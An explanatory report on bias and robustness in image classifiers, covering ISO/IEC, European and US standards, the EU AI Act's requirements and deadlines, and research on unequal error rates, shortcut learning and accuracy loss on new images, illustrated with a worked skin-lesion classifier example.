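# Bias and robustness in image classifiers: what standards recommend and how well it works

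## What bias and robustness mean for image classifiers, and which standards cover them

An image classifier is a computer model that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of categories. It might label a mole in a photograph as benign or malignant, or a weld as sound or defective. A classifier has a bias problem if it does well on average but badly for some groups of people, and a robustness problem if it does well in testing but loses accuracy when the camera, the place or the patients change. Standards bodies have published or started more than a dozen documents on these problems since 2021, and the European Union's AI Act will make some of the underlying duties legally binding for high-risk systems from December 2027.

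### From pixels to a decision

An image reaches the classifier as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. Nearly all current image classifiers are neural networks, which pass those numbers through many layers of arithmetic governed by adjustable values called weights. To set the weights, developers collect images with known labels, run a batch through the network and compute a loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs depart from the labels. An algorithm then changes each weight slightly to lower the loss and moves on to the next batch. Many developers start with a network already trained on a large general image collection and adjust it.

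The loss is normally an average over all the training images. If four in five images show lighter skin, those images have four fifths of the weight in that average, so training can greatly reduce the loss while errors on images of darker skin barely change. Training does not distinguish between groups unless the developers design it to.

After training, the network gives each new image a score, say 0.42 for "malignant". Someone then has to choose a decision threshold, the score at which the system flags a lesion. At a threshold of 0.5, the system would pass this lesion as benign; at 0.3, it would refer it to a dermatologist. Lowering the threshold tends to raise sensitivity (the share of malignant lesions the model finds) and reduce specificity (the share of benign lesions it clears), so whoever sets it has to judge which mistake is worse. If malignant lesions score lower on darker skin,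 a single threshold will also miss a larger share of them there than on lighter skin.

### Two senses of bias

In statistics, an estimate is biased when it misses the true value in a consistent direction, so more data of the same kind does not cancel the error. In everyday and legal use, bias means unfair treatment of people. Either can occur without the other. A classifier that underestimates cracks in photographs from one brand of camera is statistically biased but does not treat anyone unfairly. If doctors referred too few darker-skinned patients to specialists, a model trained to copy those referrals could match its labels perfectly and still refer too few of these patients.

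The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write their AI standards jointly. Their report on bias, TR 24027, defines bias neutrally as a systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects, people or groups compared with others. A mole classifier is biased in this sense by design, because it treats malignant and benign lesions differently. "Unwanted bias" is a systematic difference in how a system treats groups or performs for them that its makers or the law regard as unacceptable.

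It is not fully settled who decides which bias is unwanted. According to DIN, the German standards body, the scope of the draft European standard on bias, prEN 18283, includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". That wording gives the companies that build and use a system a large say in what counts, although the scope also places it in the context of the AI Act, whose own test depends on harm and discrimination.

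### Robustness

The draft standard ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 (ISO, 2025), on statistical testing of neural networks, defines robustness as the ability of an AI system to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances". No real system could meet that literally, so the draft considers robustness relative to the intended domain, the range of images and conditions a system is designed to handle. In-domain robustness concerns rare or difficult conditions inside that range. For a classifier designed for clinic photographs of moles, these could include a hair across the mole or a little blur. Out-of-distribution robustness concerns conditions that typically fall outside the range, such as pictures from patients' own phones, and also familiar kinds of data in unfamiliar proportions.

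Testing a system outside its domain does not mean that its makers endorse using it there. ISO gives the example of a speech recogniser built for the German of Germany and tested on Austrian German, so that users can see what they would be getting. Nor does robustness have to come from the model alone. A system that detects an unusable photograph and hands the case to a doctor can achieve it through an organisational measure. (One trap in the vocabulary: the draft also uses "sensitivity" for how far a model's outputs or its confidence move when the inputs vary, which has nothing to do with the share of cancers found.)

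The claim that a classifier "is robust" carries little information on its own. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness standards for the AI Act, distinguishes robustness *of* what (the aspect of performance that has to stay stable) from robustness *to* what (the changes it has to withstand). Both depend on the use, the data and the model.

### A worked example, and why the two risks overlap

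The makers of a hypothetical skin-lesion classifier test it on 8,000 images of lighter skin and 2,000 of darker skin. In each group, 10% of the lesions are malignant. Sensitivity is 90% for lighter skin and 75% for darker skin, and specificity is 90% for both.

The model finds 720 of the 800 cancers on lighter skin (90%) and 150 of the 200 on darker skin (75%), for an overall sensitivity of 87%. Patients with darker skin make up 20% of the test but account for 50 of its 130 missed cancers. Accuracy obscures this gap even more than overall sensitivity does. The model classifies 90% of the lighter-skin images and 88.5% of the darker-skin images correctly, because most images in both groups show benign lesions, which it handles equally well on lighter and darker skin.

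Suppose a clinic adopts the model and half its patients have darker skin. Among 10,000 patients, 10% of whom again have cancer, the model finds 450 of 500 cancers on lighter skin and 375 of 500 on darker skin. Overall sensitivity falls to 82.5% and missed cancers rise from 130 to 175, although the weights, the threshold and the quality of the photographs are unchanged.

If *d* is the share of the cancers that occur on darker skin, overall sensitivity in per cent is 90 − 15*d*. The drop in overall sensitivity between two clinics equals the gap in sensitivity between the groups multiplied by the difference in *d*, here 15 points × 0.3, or 4.5 points. If sensitivity on darker skin were raised to 85%, the same change in patients would lower overall sensitivity by only 1.5 points.

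ISO's draft gives almost the same example. A speech recogniser is intended for a domain with equal numbers of men and women, but is used where 80% of speakers are men. The draft classes the resulting change in performance as a robustness concern. It classes measuring performance on separate parts of the domain as performance analysis, which it distinguishes from robustness. The same weakness in a model can therefore show up in two different tests, possibly run by different teams.

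Neither test can replace the other. If the makers had decided beforehand to accept a drop of up to 5 points, the model would pass at the new clinic but still miss a quarter of the cancers on darker skin. A model with 75% sensitivity in both groups would have the same sensitivity for any mix of the two, but it would find fewer cancers than the original. Closing the gap between groups also does not by itself make the model robust to blur or a new camera.

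### What kind of document a "standard" is

People use "standard" loosely for documents that differ in authority. A technical report collects definitions, methods and experience, and sets no requirements. One now in preparation, an overview of the standards that support the AI Act, will contain neither guidance nor requirements, according to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*. A technical specification can contain requirements, but ISO publishes one when the technique is still developing or agreement on a full standard is not yet close. An International Standard has been through the complete process of national comment and voting.

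At ISO, a Draft International Standard (DIS) goes to the national members for comment and a vote, a stage called enquiry. A final draft may follow, and then publication. The 2025 text of 24029-3 carries a warning that it may change without notice and must not be called an International Standard. In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC mark a draft "prEN" and a finished standard "EN". A draft usually goes through enquiry and then a formal vote before publication. Under a decision described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), however, drafts of the AI standards that are approved at enquiry can go straight to publication. Comments are then held over for the next version, so objections to an enquiry draft may not change the first edition. The two bodies call this measure exceptional and temporary.

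Under the ISO and IEC drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement, which an organisation has to meet before it can claim to conform, and "should" marks a recommendation, which it can depart from and still make the claim. The 24029-3 draft uses "shall" for setting the threshold for an acceptable performance drop before the assessment. It uses "should" for taking care that the test data are independent of the training data, and only as far as is reasonably practical. For an image classifier, this independence is arguably as important as the threshold, since near-duplicates of training images can inflate any test result.

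Most standards are voluntary, but a company must follow one if a contract, a regulator or a law requires it, or if the company claims to conform to it.

### Who has written what

A joint ISO and IEC subcommittee, SC 42, writes the international AI standards, and a joint CEN and CENELEC committee, JTC 21, writes the European ones. In July 2026, SC 42 had published 44 documents and had 48 under development, while JTC 21 had published 18 and had 35 under development, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité.

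The most directly usable published text on bias is TS 12791 (ISO, 2024), which describes techniques for treating unwanted bias in classification and regression across a system's life cycle. Its European counterpart is less mature. James Davenport, who convenes the working group responsible for it, outlined the standard in a slide deck, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, and wrote "help welcomed" beside the clause on measures of bias. A full draft has since appeared, and DIN's edition is dated November 2026.

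Robustness has moved between parts of prEN 18229, the planned European "AI trustworthiness framework", and catalogues still list it inconsistently. DIN's entry for Part 2 is titled "Accuracy and robustness", while StandICT.eu and Portail Qualité both call Part 2 "Transparency". The DIN title appears to be left over from an older DIN record for the same work item, which did describe accuracy and robustness. The abstract now under that title covers only transparency. According to DIN, accuracy and robustness have had their own projects, Parts 4 and 5, since 4 August 2026, but neither record lists a draft. A developer who wants detailed text on robustness testing today has to use the ISO and IEC series, which gives no legal protection under the AI Act.

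American bodies have taken a looser approach. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance organised around four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It treats managing harmful bias as part of trustworthiness and places robustness under validity and reliability. NIST's Special Publication 1270, from March 2022, is narrower and more useful for understanding the causes of bias. It distinguishes three kinds: systemic bias, which comes from institutions and history, statistical and computational bias, and human bias. The lesion classifier could have all three if dermatology clinics see few darker-skinned patients, lighter skin dominates the training loss, and labellers have less practice reading lesions on dark skin. IEEE 7003-2024, from the engineering association IEEE,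 sets out a process for identifying and documenting bias while a system is built and used.

| Document | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Bias in AI systems and AI-aided decisions | Published technical report (2021); European edition 2023 |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression | Published technical specification (October 2024) |
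| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Overview of robustness assessment for neural networks | Published technical report (2021) |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Robustness assessment by formal (mathematical) methods | Published International Standard (2023) |
| ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 | Robustness assessment by statistical methods | Draft; enquiry vote closed by June 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Measuring the performance of classifiers | Published technical specification (2022) |
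| ISO/IEC DIS 4213 | Replacement for TS 4213, adding regression, clustering and recommendation | Draft; under enquiry in June 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 5259 series | Data quality for analytics and machine learning | Published |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluation methods for accurate computer vision systems | Under development |
| prEN 18283 | Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias | Draft; German edition November 2026 |
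| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | Under development |
| prEN 18229, Parts 1 to 3 | Logging; transparency; human oversight | Part 1 draft under enquiry from May 2026; Part 2 draft listed in Germany for January 2027; Part 3 under development |
| prEN 18229, Parts 4 and 5 | Accuracy; robustness | Projects begun August 2026; no draft listed |
| IEEE 7003-2024 | Process for addressing algorithmic bias | Published standard |
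| NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | Managing AI risks, including harmful bias | Published voluntary guidance (2023) |
| NIST SP 1270 | Identifying and managing bias in AI | Published guidance (2022) |

### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as biometrics and recruitment.

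Article 10 requires training, validation and test sets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must be appropriate for the people and setting in which the system will operate. Providers, the companies that put the system on the market, must examine the data for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them.

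To compare error rates by skin tone, the makers of the lesion classifier may need health data or data revealing ethnic origin, which have special protection under EU privacy law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the permission to use such data from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk. Providers and deployers may use the data only when strictly necessary and when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. The provider must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

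Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life cycle. Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, systems should be resilient to errors, inconsistencies and faults. If a system keeps learning after sale, its developers must also limit the risk that biased outputs feed into later inputs.

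The article does not specify how much robustness is "appropriate". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. Standards should supply the missing detail, but *Lost in Vagueness* found the planned ones still too general to offer developers a range of technical options suited to a system's purpose. Work on Part 5 of prEN 18229 has only just begun, so there is not yet a text that could address this criticism.

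A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request to support EU legislation. After publication, the Commission reviews it and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. A system that complies with the standard then has a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission's *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes* explains that this puts the burden on authorities to disprove compliance. Providers may also prove compliance without using the standard. An ISO document gives no such presumption unless it becomes a European standard and goes through the same steps.

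According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the harmonised standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one, on quality management, has been published. The rest, including those on data, bias, accuracy and robustness, are still in development.

Legislators gave that delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, which had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. Under the European Union's amendment, Articles 10 and 15 apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready.

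Medical devices fall under Annex I, so a lesion classifier that qualifies as high-risk must meet the requirements by August 2028. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal or better protection, and it may limit how Articles 9 to 15 apply in those areas, which could reduce the provider's duties. If a model is lawfully on sale before August 2028, the high-risk rules don't apply to it until its makers significantly change its design. The exception is a model meant for use by public authorities, whose provider and users must comply by 2 August 2030.

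## Failures that recur in image classifiers

The 15-point gap in the skin-lesion example is invented, but researchers have measured larger gaps in commercial products. They have also found networks that diagnosed pneumonia partly from which hospital took the X-ray, and shown that the best photo classifiers lose more than ten points of accuracy on newly collected test photographs. The best-known studies date from 2018 to 2022 and cover models that are now old. Newer models have reduced some of these failures, but others have persisted through several changes in technology.

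### Unequal error across groups

In 2017 several companies sold software that labelled faces as male or female. The benchmarks of the time revealed little about its accuracy on darker skin, since 80% of the people in one and 86% in another had lighter skin. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) introduced a new test made from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist placed each face on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale of skin types. The researchers compared the software's accuracy on the lighter and darker halves of the scale, separately for women and men.

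| Share of the group misclassified | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

(The paper calls these error rates one minus the positive predictive value, which is a different quantity. They add up to the overall rates only as shares of each group misclassified.)

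Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the portraits but more than 60% of each product's errors. Testing by skin colour alone would have greatly understated the problem for these women. Face++ had an error rate of 16.5% for darker-skinned people overall, less than half its rate for darker-skinned women, because it was most accurate on darker-skinned men.

Photographs from some of the African parliaments varied more in pose and lighting, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison within South Africa, where the portraits were consistent and skin types varied widely. Microsoft's classifier misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and made no other errors. Skin colour may still not be the direct cause, because it can correlate with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training images, which the companies did not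 disclose. The figures are for the versions on sale in spring 2017, and later versions have since been re-audited.

Missing a disease is usually a more serious error. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained networks on each of three large American collections of chest X-rays and on all three combined (707,626 images). They counted an underdiagnosis when a network gave the label "no finding" to a patient whose record listed a disease, so the underdiagnosis rate is one minus the sensitivity to disease of any kind.

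In the collection with the fullest patient records, from a Boston hospital, the networks missed disease more often in women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. They also missed it more often in Hispanic women than in white women. In another collection, from a research hospital that selects its patients, the networks missed disease most often in men and in people over 80, although the collection had few images of the oldest group.

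The Boston groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms. Random noise would have raised both kinds of error, so the networks were biased towards labelling these patients healthy. The researchers think the data is probably the cause. Doctors already underdiagnose some of these groups, and software had extracted the training labels from doctors' reports.

Far fewer of the young patients were ill, which could explain part of the age gap more simply, without any error in the labels. A network that picks up signs of youth will tend to give young patients lower disease scores. With one threshold for everyone, it will then miss more of the young patients who are ill and raise fewer false alarms about the rest. The misses would be just as serious if this were the cause.

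The choice of measure can also change which group looks worse off. Among patients the networks classified as healthy, the share who were actually ill tended to be higher for men and for older people, because illness was more common in those groups.

Image classifiers can be less accurate for some groups of people even when the images show only objects. Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of household objects from 264 homes in 54 countries, with each family's income recorded. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) tested five commercial recognition services and one research model on 117 categories of these objects. They counted an answer as correct if any of the top five predictions matched the label. Accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with incomes below $50 a month than for homes with incomes above $3,500, and about 15 points lower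 in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. All six systems labelled a photograph of soap from Nepal as food.

DeVries and colleagues think the way people gathered training images best explains these failures. Three of the most popular collections contained few pictures from Africa, India, China or South-East Asia. Their makers also searched the web in English, and a search for the same thing in Hindi returns visibly different pictures. To separate the possible causes, *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) had annotators record how some 14,000 Dollar Street images differed from typical ones in pose, size, style and how much of the object was hidden.

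Some of the gap may come from the labels. Dollar Street sometimes names an object by its use, so "refrigerator" can mean a pot that keeps food cool. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) added a second label with the object's ordinary name, such as "straw mat" for a picture filed under "bed". A model that answered "straw mat" would be right about the object but marked wrong under the original label. The 2019 figures therefore mix recognition failures with disagreements about names, though calling soap food is still a recognition failure.

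The X-ray gap has persisted even as developers have changed how they build models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested a vision-language model, which learns from images paired with text, on the same Boston collection. Underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by around 20%. As in 2021, groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms.

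### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates this using 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. Of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 34.2% were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the others.

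The performance measure was AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia than to one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH images reached 0.931 on new images from those two sources combined and 0.815 on images from Indiana. When the same network was tested on each of its two sources separately, it reached 0.805 on Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on NIH images.

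A pneumonia model scored higher on pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH than on X-rays from either hospital alone, because much of its pooled score came from telling the hospitals apart. Another network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each. A rule that ignored the image and ranked X-rays by their hospital's pneumonia rate had an AUC of 0.861. Because this rule gives only two possible scores, its AUC is the average of Mount Sinai's share of the pneumonia cases (about 91%) and NIH's share of the X-rays without pneumonia (about 80%), or roughly 0.86.

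Training reinforces this behaviour because recognising the hospital lowers the average loss. Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5% overall had pneumonia but the rate at each hospital varied. In the group with rates of 9.9% and 0.1%, a model that gives every X-ray a 5% chance of pneumonia has an average cross-entropy loss of 0.199. A model that recognises the hospital and predicts that hospital's rate has a loss of 0.165, a sixth lower, before it has learned anything about lungs. When both hospitals have a rate of 5%, recognising the hospital does not lower the loss.

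The experiment confirmed this. Networks trained with unequal rates did better than networks from the balanced group on new images from the same two hospitals, but not on images from Indiana. Developers usually test on images set aside from the same collection. Those images contain the same shortcut, so a network that learned it in training can also use it to score well on the test.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers trained classifiers on X-rays of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using 408 positive images, mostly from scientific publications, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Their network lost half of its predictive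 performance when tested on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

To find out what the network was using, the researchers mapped the parts of each image that most affected its output, then altered those parts. X-rays carry a small marker showing the patient's left or right side, and the style of marker differed between the two sources. Pasting in the marker style more common among positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and had a larger effect than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds, because patients' positions differed between the sources. Simpler networks lost just as much performance at new hospitals.

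Testing at another hospital is the usual defence, and it caught this failure, but it will not catch every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam well across hospitals. If infected patients are more often men at both hospitals, a model can improve its predictions at both by recognising men, and its external score will look sound. Taking positive and negative images from similar sources did not solve the problem either, as networks trained only on images from Valencia also did poorly elsewhere.

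The case closest to the skin-lesion example involves surgical ink. Dermatologists often mark a suspicious mole with a violet pen before removing it. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) photographed 130 lesions, 23 of them melanomas, with and without such marks, and ran the images through a network already approved as a medical device for the European market. The share of benign moles it correctly classified as benign fell from 84.1% without ink to 45.8% with ink, so false alarms rose from 17 to 58 out of 107.

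With ink markings in the pictures, sensitivity rose from 95.7% to 100%, so checking only for missed cancers would have suggested that the ink helped. When the researchers cropped the marked pictures closely around the lesion, specificity rose to 97.2%, well above the figure for clean skin. Something else in the surroundings or framing had therefore probably been causing false alarms too. The researchers suspect that the training images of melanomas had more ink than the others, but they did not show this directly. The sensitivity figures are imprecise because the test included only 23 melanomas.

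Hospital markers and ink are visible, but classifiers can also use signals that people may not see. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, which radiologists generally believe they cannot do themselves. AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays and remained high at outside hospitals. The researchers tested ordinary explanations, but none accounted for these results. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build gave about 0.65. In most cases, the networks performed almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole.

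A patient's race could therefore become a shortcut, as the hospital did in the pneumonia study. Suppose that doctors miss a disease more often in Black patients, so the records show less of it. A network can then lower its training loss by recognising Black patients and giving them lower disease scores. Deleting race from the patient file would not prevent this, because the network can detect race from the image. The networks in the 2021 underdiagnosis study received only images, and their error rates still differed by race. However, the ability to detect race is not evidence that a particular diagnostic model uses it, and Gichoya and colleagues do not treat the ability itself as the main concern.

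The finding also does not extend to every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) found that networks could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound videos at more than one institution, but their predictions of race were less accurate and transferred poorly. To predict race, the networks seemed to rely on other characteristics that vary with race in large groups of patients.

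Shortcuts persist, and some recent work looks for them in the data before anyone trains a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks built to detect a single suspected shortcut, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate positive from negative cases, the dataset contains that shortcut. The paper found both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available COVID-19 dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) still names shortcut learning as a major reason why so few COVID-19 models were fit for clinics, and warns that more data does not necessarily help. This is a judgement about earlier work, not a new measurement, but it is consistent with how shortcut learning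 works, since a model can learn the same shortcut from a larger dataset with the same imbalance.

### Loss of accuracy on new images

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that researchers have used to train and rank classifiers for more than a decade. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second test set for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by following the original procedure. They took 10,000 pictures from the same website, Flickr, and a similar period, and had online workers check the labels in the same way. Every model was less accurate on the new pictures, mostly by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%.

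Chance could not explain a drop of that size, since the margin of error with 10,000 images is about one point. Another suspicion was that years of tuning had fitted models to the old test pictures. In that case, the newest models should have lost the most. They lost slightly less than the older ones, and the ranking hardly changed. A straight line described the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

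The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they rebuilt the test from only the easiest candidates, the classifiers nearly matched their original scores.

Part of the drop in accuracy on the new test set came from how its images were selected rather than from weaknesses in the models. To match the original test, Recht and colleagues had used the share of workers who agreed that a picture showed its category. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) points out that a few workers' answers give only a noisy estimate of this share. Some pictures get a high figure by luck, so the new set can contain more ambiguous pictures than the original even when the measured shares match. A model's accuracy figure therefore depends on how people chose the test images, even when they followed the same instructions.

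People usually photograph a chair upright, from the front and in a room, and a classifier can learn to expect that. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid workers to photograph objects in their homes, with positions, backgrounds and viewpoints picked at random by a computer. This produced 50,000 images in 313 categories, 113 of which also appear in ImageNet. On those shared categories, leading ImageNet models performed 40–45% worse than they did on ImageNet, although most of the objects were centred and in full view. ObjectNet uses ordinary photographs, unlike tests that add artificial blur or noise or alter pixels to cause an error.

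Models that learn from images and captions have narrowed the gap, but developers can easily reopen it. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) gives results for a version of CLIP, a vision-language model from OpenAI, before and after fine-tuning, meaning further training on ImageNet:

| Test set | CLIP as released | After ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.4% | 81.3% |
| Re-collected ImageNet | 61.9% | 70.6% |
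| Sketches | 48.3% | 45.1% |
| Art and other renditions | 77.6% | 65.6% |
| Photographs chosen because models fail on them | 50.1% | 36.6% |

For a model that scores 68.4% on ImageNet, the 2019 line predicts 55.7% on the re-collected set, so the released CLIP did about six points better than expected. After fine-tuning, it scored almost exactly the 70.0% that the line predicts. Fine-tuning raised its ImageNet accuracy by 13 points, but removed most of its advantage on new photographs and lowered its accuracy on renditions by 12 points. A developer who tested the fine-tuned model only on the task it was tuned for would see only the gain.

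The best general-purpose image models have improved further. *TuringViT* (2026), from the carmaker Xpeng, reports an average of 83.6% on six benchmarks, including ObjectNet, without training on the benchmarks' labels. Such an average is strong evidence of progress, but it can hide a weak result on any one benchmark.

Large multimodal models, the kind behind chatbots, can also classify images, though they looked poor at it in early comparisons. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, found that much of the shortfall came from the test. They relabelled 31,250 ImageNet pictures and found that 38% showed objects from more than one category, although the original labels allow only one. The new labels raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 76.4% to 82.4%, while the best conventional classifier's score barely changed, from 90.1% to 90.0%.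 Where the new label for a single object contradicted the old one, GPT-4o was right more often than the conventional model (38% against 27%), apparently because conventional models had learned some of ImageNet's labelling mistakes.

Much stronger models have replaced GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but the measurement problems are likely to last longer. Kisel and colleagues found that multiple-choice questions inflate accuracy, and that replacing random wrong options with easily confused ones lowers it by 10–15%. Models also sometimes answer with a category that is not on the list they were given.

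The way a user words a prompt can act like a decision threshold. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (2025) compared two ways of having the model name the objects in a picture. With the first, 97.5% of the objects it named were present, but it found only 76% of the objects in the picture. With the second, the figures were 89% and 88%. A developer who rewords a prompt may therefore unintentionally change the balance between missed cases and false alarms.

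The latest models' accuracy still depends on the test. *AdaLoop* (2026) tested them on 24 kinds of visual puzzle, such as matching shapes, completing jigsaws and folding. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 92.6% of the standard puzzles and 80.6% of those from a shifted set. Gemini 4 Argon fell from 87.6% to 73.0%, and Claude Opus 5.5 from 71.3% to 48.7%. None had special training on either set, so the shifted puzzles may just be harder, much as the re-collected photographs were. Solving puzzles is also a different task from recognising a mole. Still, even the strongest model lost 12 points and Claude Opus 5.5 lost 22.6, so a buyer could not have worked out a model's second score from its first.

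A medical image classifier can become less accurate even without a change of hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 X-ray model on two sets of patients from the same institution. AUC was 0.76 on the first set, which ran to February 2021, and 0.67 on the second, which overlapped with it in time but continued to January 2022. Progress on everyday photographs may not carry over to hospital images, because these are scarcer and change with equipment, patients and the disease itself.

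### From an error gap to harm

These studies measured errors on stored images or on pictures taken for the experiment. None followed people to see whether a classifier's mistakes harmed them. An error harms people only if someone uses the classifier, its output influences a decision, nobody corrects the mistake in time, and the decision has consequences.

The studies differ in how much of the path from error to harm they show. The face-labelling software was on sale, but its errors matter far more in some uses than in others, and the audit did not examine any particular use. The ink study tested an approved device whose extra false alarms could lead to unnecessary surgery, but the researchers had added the ink themselves. The COVID-19 networks were reconstructions of published models, few of which were fit for clinical use, so relatively few patients may have been exposed to their errors.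 For chest X-rays, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues describe a plausible route to harm. If a hospital uses the model to decide whom a doctor sees first, a patient it wrongly clears will wait longer. They did not measure such delays or compare the networks' misses with those doctors would have made in the same patients.

In the skin-lesion example, the same model error rates can leave very different numbers of cancers undetected, depending on what the clinic does with the model's results. At the clinic where half the patients have darker skin, the model misses 125 cancers on darker skin and 50 on lighter skin. If a dermatologist also examines everyone and catches 80% of the missed cancers, 25 remain undetected on darker skin and 10 on lighter skin. If the dermatologist is less practised with darker skin and catches only 60% of the missed cancers there, 50 remain undetected on darker skin and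 10 on lighter skin, which doubles the ratio between the groups from 2.5 to 5. If the clinic sends home everyone the model clears, all 175 missed cancers go undetected.

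## Decide who could be harmed, where the classifier will be used and what counts as a pass

The harm from a missed cancer depends on what a clinic does with the classifier's results. Developers therefore need to know how people will use a classifier before they can say how many errors are acceptable, and the standards ask them to settle this in writing before they test. For bias, the final draft of ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (TS 12791, 2024) starts with the people affected and works towards pass marks. For robustness, the draft of ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (24029-3, 2025) has similar requirements for the same stage of a project.

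### The people affected

Under TS 12791, an organisation must keep identifying stakeholders throughout development. It should consider anyone whom unwanted bias could foreseeably help or harm, including people who never use the system. For the skin-lesion classifier, these include the patients it assesses, the nurses who take the photographs, the dermatologists who read the results and the earlier patients whose pictures trained it. The at-risk groups are the stakeholders whom bias could harm, and a combination of traits can define such a group, as with older women with darker skin. Asking stakeholders can reveal problems that a developer would not think to test for. A nurse, for example, may know that one clinic's camera washes out dark skin.

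The wording is weaker for developers than for clinics. Organisations that deploy or operate a system "shall" consider the people it makes decisions about, but other organisations only "should". The company that trains the model and sets its threshold could therefore claim to conform even if it gave patients little thought. A later clause partly closes this gap by requiring every organisation to consider at-risk groups present in its data, even if nobody has labelled them. Unlabelled groups matter because a network can pick up a trait such as race from the image alone.

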